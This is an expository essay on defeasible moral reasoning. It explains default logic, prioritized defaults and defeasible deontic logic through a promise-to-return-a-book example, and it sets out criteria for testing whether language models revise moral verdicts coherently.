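# Testing whether language models revise moral verdicts coherently: default logic, priorities and defeasible deontic logic

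## How one more fact can overturn a moral verdict

Defeasible reasoning supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so a further fact can overturn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the study of such reasoning to Aristotle, who held that practical life relies on generalisations true only "for the most part", and credits artificial intelligence research with much of the recent interest. Much moral judgement is defeasible. A short description of an act is often enough to reach a verdict that it is obligatory, permitted or wrong, and one more sentence is often enough to reverse that verdict.

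From about 1980, logicians and computer scientists built systems that specify exactly when to withdraw a conclusion and when to keep it. Two of them are closely relevant to moral questions. Default logic uses rules that license a conclusion unless something in the case blocks it, and defeasible deontic logic applies the same idea to duties and permissions. Once someone has written down the rules and their ranking, such a system can give an answer for each set of facts. Those answers could serve as a standard for evaluating language models, which people now ask moral questions.

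### A promise to return a book

Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this kind of reversal. If every book in a shop costs five pounds, and this is a book in the shop, then it costs five pounds, and learning more cannot change that while both premises stand. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If a set of premises S entails a conclusion C, then every larger set containing S also entails C. The encyclopedia article *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) describes the alternative, in which new information may lead a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion "even though none of the original premises is retracted".

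Suppose you borrowed a book from Sam and promised to return it today. Then you ought to return it today. Now suppose we add one more fact to the description without removing anything.

| | Added fact | Returning the book to Sam today |
|---|---|---|
| a | Only you can save a drowning child, and doing so makes you miss the return | No longer obligatory, and wrong if it means leaving the child |
| b | Given (a), someone else has already rescued the child | Obligatory again |
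| c | Sam stole the book from a library | No longer obligatory |
| d | The cover is blue | Still obligatory |
| e | You kept the book without excuse | Still your duty, which you broke; you also owe Sam an apology |
| f | Sam lets you keep it another week | No longer obligatory, though permitted |

Writing the exceptions into the rule would not let a monotonic logic reach the ordinary verdict. The rule would be that if you promised to return a book, no child is drowning, the lender did not steal it, and so on, then you ought to return it. Nobody can list every exception in advance. Even with a complete list, you could not conclude that you owe Sam the book, because the base case leaves open whether a child is drowning or Sam stole the book. People do conclude it because they presume that nothing unusual is going on, and a further fact can overturn that presumption.

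### Ross's prima facie duties

This picture comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then being able to prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Ross thought that breaking it is justified because two duties apply, and relieving distress is here "more of a duty" than keeping the promise.

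Ross called both of these prima facie duties, as distinct from duties proper. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross disliked the label, partly because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may prove illusory. Your promise to Sam gives you a real reason to keep it, even while you swim out to the child.

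Prima facie rightness is the monotonic part of moral thinking. Ross held that it comes from one feature of an act and remains when others are added, just as an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area or the size of its third angle. On his view, actual rightness depends on the act's "whole nature", so no general description of an act can settle it. He qualified this in a footnote, saying that many features of an act make no difference to its rightness, although one cannot dismiss any of them without consideration. The blue cover makes no difference here, but it would if Sam owned a blue copy and a red one and you had promised to bring back the blue one.

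A new fact can also reverse a verdict under theories other than Ross's. G. E. Moore, Ross's main opponent, held that the only duty is to produce the most good, so the drowning child overturns the duty to return the book on his view as well. The two theories disagree when breaking a promise would do only slightly more good than keeping it. If keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, Moore's view requires you to break it, but Ross thought only a much greater disparity could justify that. Kant, as Ross read him, did not allow breaking a promise to relieve distress, so even fact (a) would not change the verdict.

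Which facts overturn a verdict is therefore partly a moral question that logic alone does not answer. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) makes the same point about its own subject, which covers how reasons combine but leaves open which reasons there are. Ross did not supply a ranking either. He wrote that promises, reparation and gratitude carry a good deal of stringency, but that beyond this there are no general rules for comparing prima facie duties.

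### Outweighed reasons and disabled ones

Fact (a) is a case of rebutting defeat, in which a reason loses to a stronger reason for a conflicting conclusion. Nair and Horty give a very similar example, in which you are on your way to lunch with Emma when you find your friend Max drowning in a canal.

The philosopher John Pollock pointed out that reasons can also fail through undercutting defeat, in which a reason stops counting as a reason even if nothing supports the opposite conclusion. Nair and Horty illustrate this with an example about belief. Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable about such things. You no longer have a reason to believe that Tweety is a bird, but Rachael, who may not know what Tweety is, hasn't given you a reason to believe that it isn't.

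The same thing happens with reasons for action. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described a man, Colin, who must decide whether to send his son to a private school and has promised his wife to consider only the boy's interests. Colin worries about undermining public education, but after the promise that worry no longer enters the decision, however weighty it is. Similarly, Sam's extension, fact (f), means that the promise no longer gives you a reason to return the book today, though the extension is not itself a reason against returning it.

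Fact (c) is harder to classify. The natural reading is undercutting, because the promise to return the book to Sam depended on the book being Sam's, and it was not. But the theft also gives the library a claim, which looks like rebuttal because it supports taking the book somewhere else. Ross's view favours rebuttal, since prima facie duties always bind in some sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains. Jonathan Dancy, a critic of moral principles, holds instead that further facts can neutralise a reason or even reverse it. Both readings give the same verdict for today, but their verdicts differ if we add that the library has closed and nobody else has a claim to the book. The duty to Sam then returns if the library's claim was merely outweighing the promise, but not if the theft disabled the promise.

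A conclusion can return in this way whenever something defeats its defeater, which logicians call reinstatement. Fact (b) is a clear example, because the rescue removes the emergency without adding any reason to return the book. If (a) were absent, the rescue would be irrelevant to whether the book should be returned.

Some facts weaken a reason without removing it, so they can be relevant to a verdict even when they don't change it. In Nair and Horty's example, Eric says a distant animal is a bird and Susan says it isn't. Learning that Eric has poor eyesight weakens the reason to believe him. Likewise, if Sam has a second copy of the book at home, you should still return the one you borrowed, but a smaller emergency might now excuse you.

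### Exceptions and violations

By midnight, facts (a) and (e) may have led to the same visible result, with the book on your shelf and Sam without it. But (a) is an exception, because you had no duty, all things considered, to return the book today, while (e) is a violation, because you had that duty and broke it.

In *Violated obligations in a defeasible deontic logic*, van der Torre (1994) insisted on a "fundamental difference between a violated and a defeated obligation", against some logicians who had hoped to treat violated duties as one more instance of defeasible reasoning. In *Cancelling and overshadowing*, van der Torre and Tan (1995) said that another obligation cancels a duty, whereas a violation only overshadows it. The apology in (e) depends on this distinction because it is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because you violated another. If the first duty had lapsed,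 there would be nothing to apologise for.

Asking whether you owe Sam anything is not a reliable way to find violations, though. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise to relieve distress still feels "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. So a model confuses an exception with a violation if it says you acted wrongly in case (a), but not if it only advises you to explain yourself to Sam and bring the book tomorrow.

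### Learning more, and the case changing

Fact (c) was true all along, but you have only just learned it. Ross considered someone who believes act A is their duty, then learns more and sees that their duty was act B. That person should say that B was the right act, perhaps adding that they were not to blame for doing A. So when you learn of the theft, you should also revise your verdict about this morning. You never had a duty to hand the book to Sam, though nobody could fairly have blamed you for doing it.

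Fact (f) changes the case itself. You had the duty this morning, and you have been free of it only since Sam spoke. Someone who revises the verdict about this morning makes an error, even if their verdict about this afternoon is right.

When a case changes, you also have to decide what stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969 while designing programs to reason about events, and called it the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they needed a presumption of inertia, under which any condition persists unless an event or a law of change requires otherwise. Sam's extension changes only the deadline, so you still owe Sam the book next week.

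Facts (a) and (b) contradict each other if they describe the same moment, because you cannot be the only person able to save a child whom someone else has already saved. They are consistent if they describe different times. For example, at three o'clock only you could reach the child, but at five past three a lifeguard arrived and reached the child before you, leaving enough of the afternoon for the trip to Sam's. If a test omits the times, only the order of the sentences indicates them, so swapping two sentences may change the case.

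### Four demands on revision

Anyone who revises verdicts coherently should meet four demands:

1. Change the verdict when an added fact defeats the reason behind it, as (a), (c) and (f) do.
2. Keep the verdict when the added fact does not defeat it, as with (d), and with (e), where the duty stands although you broke it.
3. Return to the verdict when something defeats the defeater, as (b) does.
4. Give the same verdict for the same facts, in whatever order or wording they come.

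Meeting only one of these demands is little evidence of coherent revision. A reasoner who never changes the verdict fully satisfies the second. A reasoner who reverses the verdict whenever a fact is added satisfies the first and appears to satisfy the third, because two reversals restore the original verdict. Only the blue cover reveals this problem, because the reasoner reverses the verdict even though the added fact is irrelevant.

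The second demand resembles cautious monotony, a principle in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* explains that adding a conclusion you have already drawn to your premises should not make you give up any others. For example, if you have worked out that you owe Sam the book, and someone then tells you so, your other conclusions should stay the same.

The fourth demand is the easiest to check without taking a side in ethics, but it depends on what counts as the same facts. Ross observed that any act has indefinitely many correct descriptions. In his example, someone who has promised to return a friend's book posts it, which also secures the friend's receipt of it and gives Post Office officials a few moments' work. All three descriptions are true, but nobody could tell from the last that a promise was at stake. A rewording tests the fourth demand only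 if it keeps every fact that bears on the verdict.

### Verdicts from a few lines

These demands matter for language models because the questions they receive often include only a few lines of description. Judges are in a similar position. As the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noted in 1949, they must decide cases on the facts that the two parties choose to present.

An early system called Delphi returned moral judgements on simple actions without any surrounding context. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *ClarifyDelphi* that offering someone a cup of coffee is fine unless that person is a toddler, and that lying to a friend may be acceptable if it protects the friend's life. They trained a second system to ask for the missing fact, rewarding it for questions whose possible answers would make Delphi's judgements differ most. "Who did you offer the coffee to?" is a better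 question by that standard than "When did you offer it?"

They also asked five people to write such questions for each of 6,425 situations. More than one person asked exactly the same question in only about 10% of the situations. Some of this variation was in phrasing, but people also asked about different facts. Given a line about tipping people decently, one person asked whether the service was good and another asked whether you could afford it. Delphi is now several generations out of date, but a newer model given only that line still has to assume answers to both questions or ask.

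## Default logic, with and without priorities

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published *A Logic for Default Reasoning* in 1980, and most later work on default rules builds on it. Reiter kept ordinary deductive logic and added rules with three parts. The prerequisite is something you have already established. The justification is something that must be consistent with what you accept. The conclusion is what the rule then lets you add. Your promise to Sam gives the rule

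promise : return / return

Here *promise* means that you promised to return Sam's book today, and *return* means that you return it today. If you promised, and nothing you accept rules out returning the book, you may conclude *return*. Parent (2011) explains in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic* that when a rule expresses a duty, its conclusion gives the content of an obligation. So deriving *return* means that you ought to return the book, whether or not you will.

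The justification replaces the endless list of exceptions, so you don't have to show that no child is drowning or that Sam got the book honestly.

### Extensions as fixed points

There is a circle in this. Whether you may apply a rule depends on everything you end up accepting, and what you end up accepting depends on which rules you apply. Reiter's solution was to guess the final set of conclusions and then check the guess. Rintanen (1998), in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*, sets out the definition. A default theory consists of a set W of known facts and a set D of default rules. For any guess E, let Γ(E) be the smallest set that

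1. contains every fact in W,
2. contains everything that follows from its own members by ordinary logic, and
3. contains the conclusion of each rule in D whose prerequisite is in Γ(E), provided that the negation of the rule's justification is not in E.

The guess E is an extension if Γ(E) = E. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, because Γ leaves it unchanged.

In the base case, W contains only *promise*. Suppose we guess that the final set consists of *promise*, *return* and their logical consequences. Nothing in that set rules out *return*, so the rule applies and produces exactly the set we guessed. If we leave *return* out of the guess, the rule still applies and adds it, so the guess fails. A guess that adds the claim that the book has a blue cover also fails, because neither the facts nor the rule supports that claim. The first guess is the theory's only extension, so you ought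 to return the book.

If we add fact (d), that the cover is blue, to W, it also appears in the extension. No rule mentions it, so the verdict doesn't change. An extension contains facts as well as duties, so finding "the cover is blue" in one doesn't mean that the cover ought to be blue. We count only statements about what you might do as verdicts.

The promise rule is what Rintanen calls normal, meaning that its justification and its conclusion are the same. Theories with only normal rules always have at least one extension. We could instead write an exception into the justification:

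promise : return and no child drowning / return

This rule does not apply when a child is drowning, so we can remove the duty in case (a) without ranking duties. But we would have to foresee each exception and write it into each rule, which is the problem we began with. Theories with such rules also sometimes have no extension.

### A drowning child without priorities

Now add fact (a). Let *drowning* mean that at three o'clock only you can save a drowning child, and let *rescue* mean that you save the child. W contains *promise*, *drowning* and the fact that you cannot both return the book and rescue the child. D contains the promise rule and a rescue rule:

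drowning : rescue / rescue

If we guess that you return the book, the facts imply that you do not rescue the child. That blocks the rescue rule, the promise rule applies, and the guess passes the check. If we guess that you rescue the child, the rescue rule applies, the promise rule is blocked, and this guess passes too. The theory therefore has two extensions, one with *return* and one with *rescue*. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) attributes such results to the order in which we apply the rules, since the rule we apply first blocks the other.

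The philosopher John Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, considers three ways to draw conclusions from a theory like this.

You could choose one extension arbitrarily. Horty thinks this is sensible but hard to turn into a definition of what follows from what. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in its design for a software agent that learns from rewards. If the agent's moral rules support several incompatible sets of obligations, it picks one at random.

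You could accept conflicting oughts by treating anything in at least one extension as obligatory. You then ought to return the book and ought to rescue the child, although you cannot do both. Horty thinks this is reasonable for duties but "crazy" for beliefs, where it would mean believing both a statement and its negation.

Or you could accept only what all the extensions share. Neither *return* nor *rescue* is in both extensions, but *return or rescue* is. On this reading, you ought to return the book or rescue the child, but the logic doesn't determine which.

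The ordinary verdict on (a) is that you should save the child, and none of these verdicts matches it. They are more plausible when the duties are evenly matched. Nair and Horty imagine that you have inadvertently promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. It seems right that you ought to dine with one or the other, and arguably you also owe a dinner to each.

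Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's *Reasons as Defaults*, found its defence of both positions convincing, the one that allows conflicting oughts and the one that doesn't. But Thomason doubted that either would be enough for someone who has to act. If the extensions are alternative plans, what they have in common may not be a coherent plan.

Horty uses an inheritance example to show a further difficulty with accepting what all extensions share. Your elderly parents have half a million dollars each, and you want to put down a deposit on a yacht that you can afford only if you inherit at least that much. Your brother says that he will inherit your father's money and you will inherit your mother's. Your sister says that she will inherit your mother's money and you will inherit your father's. Both are usually reliable. There are two extensions, and you inherit half a million in each, but from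 different parents. Horty doubts that you should pay the deposit, because your brother and sister may both be wrong. Logicians call such a result a floating conclusion, and "return the book or rescue the child" is another.

### Ranking the rules

Horty's own logic resolves conflicts with a ranking. It also shortens the notation, so that *promise → return* stands for the normal rule above. A theory now has facts W, default rules D and a priority ordering, in which some pairs of rules may have no order. Horty calls any set of these rules a scenario, which we can think of as the reasons you propose to act on. Relative to a scenario S, a rule is

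- triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, entail its premise;
- conflicted if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, entail the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated if some triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that, together with the facts, entails the negation of its conclusion;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

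A scenario S is proper if it equals the set of rules that are binding in it, so that S = Binding(S). This means you act on exactly the reasons that remain good once you act on them. An extension consists of everything that follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the rules in a proper scenario.

Suppose that the rescue rule outranks the promise rule. With two rules there are four scenarios to check.

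| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Both | Neither | Promise | Rescue |
| Promise rule only | Both | Rescue | Promise | Neither |
| Rescue rule only | Both | Promise | Promise | Rescue |
| Both rules | Both | Both | Promise | Neither |

The facts trigger both rules in every row. The promise rule is defeated in every row, because the rescue rule outranks it and you cannot follow both. In the last row, acting on both rules contradicts the facts. Anything follows from a contradiction, so both rules count as conflicted.

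Only the scenario containing just the rescue rule equals the set of rules that are binding in it. Its extension contains *rescue* and, because you cannot do both, the negation of *return*. The verdict for (a) is therefore that you ought to save the child and that it would be wrong to return the book today. The ranking has removed the second extension.

### Why the facts matter to defeat

Under the definition of defeat used here, the facts of the case can make two rules' conclusions conflict. In Horty's simplest definition, the stronger rule's conclusion must contradict the weaker rule's conclusion by itself. That works for his example of Tweety the penguin, where one rule concludes that Tweety flies and a stronger one concludes that Tweety does not. But saving a child and returning a book conflict only when the facts of the case make it impossible to do both.

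With the simplest definition, the rescue rule would not defeat the promise rule even though it has priority. The scenario containing only the promise rule would then equal the set of rules binding in it, so there would again be two extensions. Baum and colleagues use a definition that also takes the facts into account. In their example, a simulated agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. It should wait if someone is standing on the bridge, because it would otherwise push that person into the water, and it should rescue anyone who is drowning. Rescuing has priority over waiting. If the agent can do both, both rules are binding. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water, the agent cannot do both. That fact goes into W, and only the rescue rule is binding, although the rules and their ranking are the same as before.

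Horty calls these simple definitions preliminary, and two kinds of case show why they need refining. One involves rules that support themselves, such as the rule that if Sam has forgiven you, then Sam has forgiven you. In a scenario containing this rule, the rule's conclusion satisfies its premise, so the scenario equals the set of rules binding in it, and you may conclude without evidence that Sam has forgiven you. Horty therefore requires that you can build a proper scenario in stages. You start with no rules and at each stage add only those that the facts and the previous stage trigger, while still testing for conflict and defeat against the final scenario. You never add the forgiveness rule, because neither the facts nor any earlier stage triggers it. For case (a), you add the rescue rule at the first stage and nothing afterwards.

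The other involves stronger rules that defeat a weaker one only in combination. Suppose you have time for only two of three errands: returning the book, visiting a friend in hospital and collecting a child from school. The last two matter more than the book. Neither alone prevents you from returning it, so by the definition above neither defeats the promise rule, and a scenario in which you return the book and leave the child at school counts as proper. In the full definition, which Parent sets out, a set of triggered rules can jointly defeat a weaker rule. It does so if you can swap the set into the scenario in place of rules that rank below it, and the result is consistent and rules out the weaker rule's conclusion. Swapping in the hospital and school rules leaves no time to return the book, so you ought to run the two more important errands.

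Some default theories still have no proper scenario. Suppose one rule is to accept whatever Sam offers you, and a stronger rule is to decline if you are going to accept. If you act on neither, the rule to accept is binding. But acting on that rule triggers the stronger one, which defeats it. Horty mentions restricting the rules to prevent such loops, borrowing techniques from theories of truth, or accepting the result. Someone building a test would do better to discard such cases, because when a theory has no extensions, every statement is trivially in all of them.

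### Concluding the priorities themselves

So far we have stipulated the ranking. Nair and Horty list several possible sources for one. A rule about penguins takes priority over a rule about birds because it is more specific, a meteorologist's forecast over a passer-by's because it is more reliable, and a colonel's order over a major's because a colonel has a higher rank. People also argue about which reasons should have priority, and these arguments are defeasible too.

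A legal example from the computer scientist Thomas Gordon shows how this can work. A lender has possession of a ship as security for a loan but has not filed the usual statement. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, possession is enough to protect the lender's claim against other creditors, but the Ship Mortgage Act requires the lender to file. The Code is more recent, and newer laws normally prevail over older ones. However, the Act is federal law and the Code is state law, and higher authority normally prevails over lower. If authority counts for more than recency, the Act takes priority and the lender's claim is not protected.

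*Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the paper that preceded Horty's book, develops a logic for arguments of this kind. Statements such as "the rule in the Act outranks the rule in the Code" can appear among the facts or as the conclusions of default rules. Each scenario then supports its own ranking of the rules, and a scenario is proper if it passes the earlier tests under that ranking, so we still guess a scenario and check it, but the guess now includes the priorities.

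The same method can represent facts that weaken a reason without removing it. Suppose a locked-out neighbour asks you to wait with her, which would keep you from returning Sam's book as promised. Normally your promise has priority, but a more specific rule could give the neighbour priority if Sam has a second copy at home. If the theory contains both priority rules and ranks the more specific one higher, you ought to stay with your neighbour if Sam has a second copy, and return the book otherwise.

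### Switching a rule off

Horty first represented undercutting defeat with a threshold, because outranking a rule is not enough to represent it. If a scenario places a rule below the threshold, no facts can trigger that rule in the scenario. One default rule can therefore disable another if its conclusion is that the other rule falls below the threshold.

The derivation for fact (c), that Sam stole the book from a library, is simple. W contains *promise* and *theft*. D contains the promise rule and a theft rule, whose premise is *theft* and whose conclusion is that the promise rule is below the threshold. Any proper scenario must include the theft rule, because the facts trigger it and nothing opposes it. The promise rule then cannot be triggered, so the only proper scenario contains the theft rule alone. Its extension contains neither *return* nor its negation. You no longer have a duty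 to return the book to Sam, but so far nothing makes it wrong to return it.

Parent formalises the same example as a case of rebutting defeat. The rule that the theft supports returning the book to the library outranks the promise rule, and you cannot return one book to two places, so you ought to take it to the library and returning it to Sam is wrong. The threshold gives the same result if we add the library's claim to the theory. The two formalisations differ only if the library has closed and nobody else has a claim to the book. In that case, only Parent's version restores the duty to Sam.

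Fact (b), that someone else has already rescued the child, is harder to handle. Suppose a lifeguard reached the child at five past three. We keep all the facts and rules of case (a), and add a lifeguard rule that puts the rescue rule below the threshold if a lifeguard has reached the child. The rescue rule then no longer applies, which is correct, but the promise rule ranks below the rescue rule, so it falls below the threshold too. The theory therefore wrongly implies that you need not return the book.

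We can repair this by making the ranking itself a default. Suppose it is a fact that the promise rule is above the threshold, but the rescue rule outranks it only by default. Suppose also that the lifeguard rule has priority over this default ranking. While only you can save the child, the default ranking holds and you ought to save the child. When the lifeguard arrives, the lifeguard rule puts the rescue rule below the threshold, and therefore below the promise rule. This contradicts and defeats the default ranking. The only proper scenario now contains the promise rule and the lifeguard rule, so once again you ought to return the book. Restoring a defeated conclusion like this is called reinstatement, and logicians dispute whether it should always happen.

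The threshold complicates this, because excluding one rule also excludes every rule with lower priority. Horty gives an example in which this is clearly wrong. A captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore the major. You should obey the captain, but a threshold high enough to exclude the major's order also excludes the captain's. Sometimes the wider exclusion is right. If a trusted mathematician tells you that a colleague's proofs are too unreliable to consider, you should also disregard the proofs of anyone less reliable.

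Horty later replaced the threshold with a statement that a particular rule is "out", which excludes only that rule. You can still exclude everything weaker by adding a separate principle. Case (b) then needs no repair. The lifeguard rule excludes the rescue rule, so nothing defeats the promise rule and you ought to return the book.

An excluding rule can itself be excluded. In Horty's example, an object looks red to you, which is normally a reason to think it is red. It is no reason if you have taken a drug that makes everything look red, but it becomes one again if you have also taken an antidote. Learning that the library mixed up two copies and that Sam's was never stolen likewise removes the theft rule and restores the promise as a reason.

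It is an open question whether a weaker reason can exclude a stronger one by undercutting it. Nair and Horty report that Pollock did not allow this, while Horty does. For Pollock, it would matter how strong your evidence of the theft is compared with the promise, but in Horty's logic the theft rule removes the promise rule whatever their relative strength.

Fact (f), that Sam extended the deadline, excludes the promise rule for today, just as the theft does. The extension then contains neither *return* nor its negation, which we can read as meaning that you may return the book but don't have to.

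Fact (e), that you kept the book without excuse, is harder to handle. If we add to W that you did not return the book, the promise rule is conflicted in every scenario because the facts contradict its conclusion. In this logic, then, breaching the duty removes it. Worse, the extension contains the negation of *return*, which, read as before, means that you ought to have kept the book. Parent notes that Horty did not design the framework for duties that arise from violations. We can avoid the wrong verdict by leaving what you did out of W while working out what you ought to have done, but then we need another way to derive that you owe Sam an apology.

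### What has to come from outside

Once we have fixed the facts, the rules, the ranking and a way to read multiple extensions, we can calculate the verdict. The calculation doesn't test whether those inputs are right. For example, someone who held, as Ross thought Kant did, that relieving distress never justifies breaking a promise would rank the promise rule above the rescue rule. The only proper scenario would then contain the promise rule, so the correct verdict for that theory would be that saving the child is wrong, even if the theory is bad.

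Default logic also does not explain how anyone comes to have the right rules. Thomason points out that we have a good account of how people learn probabilities but not of how they learn defaults. For example, a bird that cannot fly could be evidence against the rule that birds fly, or just an exception to it. Thomason was not sure that anyone had even the beginnings of an answer. Baum and colleagues propose that an agent learn moral rules through correction. A human judge, or a program standing in for one, tells the agent when it has violated an obligation, what it should have done and for what reason. The agent revises its rules accordingly, so it learns whatever the judge believes. Their paper describes the method but leaves its evaluation for later work.

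A complete ranking may not be available either. Nair and Horty recall Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who felt that he ought to join the Free French and also that he ought to stay with his mother. These duties seem to come from such different sources that neither outranks the other, yet they are not equal, as the promises to the twins are. Horty's ordering can leave the pair unranked in both kinds of case, but this brings back two extensions and the choice between readings. The ordering also ranks only individual rules, so it does not settle whether two weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one.

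The same rules and ranking can give different verdicts in different prioritized default logics. Rintanen compares one by Gerhard Brewka with another by Franz Baader and Bernhard Hollunder, using an abstract example that we fill in here. By default you have an invitation for tonight, and by default you are busy. If you have an invitation you ought to go, and if you are busy you ought to stay at home. The rule about being busy has priority. Baader and Hollunder's logic gives one extension, in which you ought to stay at home, and Horty's definitions give the same result. Brewka's logic also allows an extension in which you ought to go, because you may apply the rule about the invitation before you have concluded that you are busy. A test therefore has to state which logic each reference verdict comes from, as well as the rules.

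### The cost of calculating a verdict

Conflicts between rules also increase the amount of computation needed. Rintanen explains that each conflict can double the number of extensions, so a theory with n independent conflicts may have 2ⁿ of them. With thirty conflicts, there could be over a billion.

One can test whether a conclusion is in every extension by searching for an extension without it. Checking a candidate extension requires testing whether sets of statements are consistent, which is itself a hard problem. A search with hard problems nested inside it in this way is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This is the level of the problem for Reiter's logic, and Rintanen proved that it is the same for Brewka's logic and for Baader and Hollunder's, so adding priorities does not make the general problem any easier. For a third logic, which compares whole extensions by the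 priorities of the rules they use, the problem is harder and is on the third level.

The computation is easier if the ranking is total, meaning that of any two rules, one outranks the other. In Brewka's logic and Baader and Hollunder's, there is then a single rule to apply next at each step, and nothing applied later can defeat it. If the facts and rules are also simple enough for ordinary deduction to be fast, the calculation takes only polynomial time, so it remains manageable as the theory grows. A partial ranking gives almost none of this benefit. Rintanen examined 14 restricted classes of rules and found that with partial rankings only two were tractable, and those only when every fact was a single basic statement or its negation.

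These results do not cover Horty's logic, and computing time hardly matters for short moral cases. A theory with six rules has 64 scenarios, which a computer can check almost instantly. Computing time becomes a problem when one large set of rules has to cover many different situations. A total ranking would then make the calculation much easier, but to supply one we would have to decide whether Sartre's student owed more to his mother or to the Free French.

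## Defeasible deontic logic: duties, permissions and violations

Default logic lost the duty to return the book in case (e), where you kept it without excuse. Defeasible deontic logic preserves the duty by representing what you ought to do separately from what you do. It derives O *return* ("you ought to return the book today") from your promise, and this is consistent with the fact that you didn't return it. You have violated the duty if the theory supports both O *return* and ¬*return*, where ¬ means "not".

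The computer scientist Guido Governatori and several co-authors developed the logic, largely with laws and contracts in mind.

### Facts, rules and superiority

*Avoiding pragmatic oddity* (Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, 2022) defines a theory as a triple D = (F, R, >). F is a set of facts, each a simple statement or the negation of one. R is a set of rules. The superiority relation > determines which of two rules prevails when their conclusions contradict each other. In this version the facts cannot include duties, because every duty must come from a rule.

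Rules come in several kinds:

- A constitutive rule (⇒) defines what counts as what. For example, a person under 18 counts as a minor.
- A prescriptive rule (⇒O) yields an obligation. A vehicle at a red light ought to stop.
- A permissive rule (⇒P) yields a permission. An emergency vehicle may drive through the red light.
- A defeater (⤳) blocks the opposite conclusion but establishes nothing itself.

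*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) illustrates defeaters with a rule that customers normally have to pay within seven days. A defeater for premium customers who place special orders removes that duty but doesn't imply that they ought to pay late.

For Sam's book we need four rules.

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | *promise* ⇒O *return* | If you promised, you ought to return the book today |
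| Rescue | *drowning* ⇒O *rescue* | If only you can save a drowning child, you ought to do so |
| Clash | O *rescue*, *clash* ⇒O ¬*return* | If you ought to save the child and cannot do both, you ought not to return the book today |
| Extension | *extension* ⇒P ¬*return* | If Sam extends the deadline, you may keep the book today |

The Clash and Extension rules are both superior to the Promise rule.

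We need the Clash rule because superiority only settles conflicts between a statement and its own negation. Returning a book and rescuing a child are not negations of each other, so without this rule the theory would support both duties, even though you cannot fulfil both. In the version of Horty's logic we used for case (a), the conflict followed from the facts. Here we have to add it as a rule, which we can do because a rule's premises may include duties.

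### Proving a duty

A rule applies if the theory proves all its premises, and fails if the theory refutes at least one of them. Refuting a statement means showing that the theory cannot prove it, which is weaker than proving its negation. Let ∼q stand for the opposite of q. The theory proves that q is obligatory, written +∂O q, if

1. some prescriptive rule r that supports q applies, and
2. for every rule s that supports ∼q, either s fails, or some rule t that supports q applies and is superior to s.

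In symbols, with R[q] for the rules that support q, condition 2 is

∀s ∈ R[∼q]: s fails, or ∃t ∈ R[q] such that t applies and t > s.

A defeater can serve as s but not as r, so it can block a duty but cannot create one. A fact is not a rule and can serve as neither, so the fact that you kept the book cannot remove your duty to return it.

The rules r and t need not be the same. Suppose Sam also needs the book for an exam tomorrow, which gives you a second reason to return it. You have two reasons to keep it: you haven't finished it, and your sister wants to borrow it. Your promise outranks your wish to finish the book, and Sam's exam outranks your sister's wish. You ought to return the book because each reason to keep it is outranked by a reason to return it, even though no single reason outranks both.

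If two opposing rules apply and neither is superior, the theory proves neither conclusion. Reiter's logic gives two extensions in such a case and leaves us to decide how to read them, whereas this logic gives one answer, which is that no duty follows. (Logicians disagree about whether such a stalemate should also spread doubt to later conclusions, a dispute over ambiguity blocking and propagation.)

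In case (a), the book is still on your shelf at midnight. The facts are *promise*, *drowning*, *clash* and ¬*return*. The Rescue rule applies and nothing opposes it, so you had a duty to save the child. The Clash rule therefore applies. The Promise rule opposes it, but the Clash rule is superior, so returning the book would have been wrong. The theory refutes O *return* because no rule for returning the book beats the Clash rule, so keeping the book did not violate any duty to return it.

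Case (b), in which a lifeguard gets to the child first, needs only a defeater from *lifeguard* to ¬*rescue*. This blocks the duty to rescue, so the Clash rule no longer applies and nothing opposes the promise. The duty to return the book holds again, without the repair to the ranking that Horty's threshold required.

### Strong and weak permission

In case (f), Sam has let you keep the book for another week. The Extension rule applies, and no rule for returning the book beats it, so the theory refutes the duty to return it today.

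Governatori and colleagues distinguish two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if the theory does not prove that it is forbidden. It is strongly permitted if some permissive rule for it applies and every prescriptive rule against it either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. After Sam's extension, you have strong permission to keep the book and weak permission to return it today, since nothing forbids returning it. Permission to do something is compatible with permission not to do it, so permissive rules never attack each other.

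If the Extension and Promise rules were unranked, the duty to return the book would still disappear, but you would have only a weak permission to keep it.

Writing Sam's extension as the prescriptive rule *extension* ⇒O ¬*return* would be a mistake, because if that rule prevailed, it would oblige you to keep the book. Governatori and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights. If we represent the sign as a rule for an obligation, and that rule prevails, every driver at the lights has to turn round.

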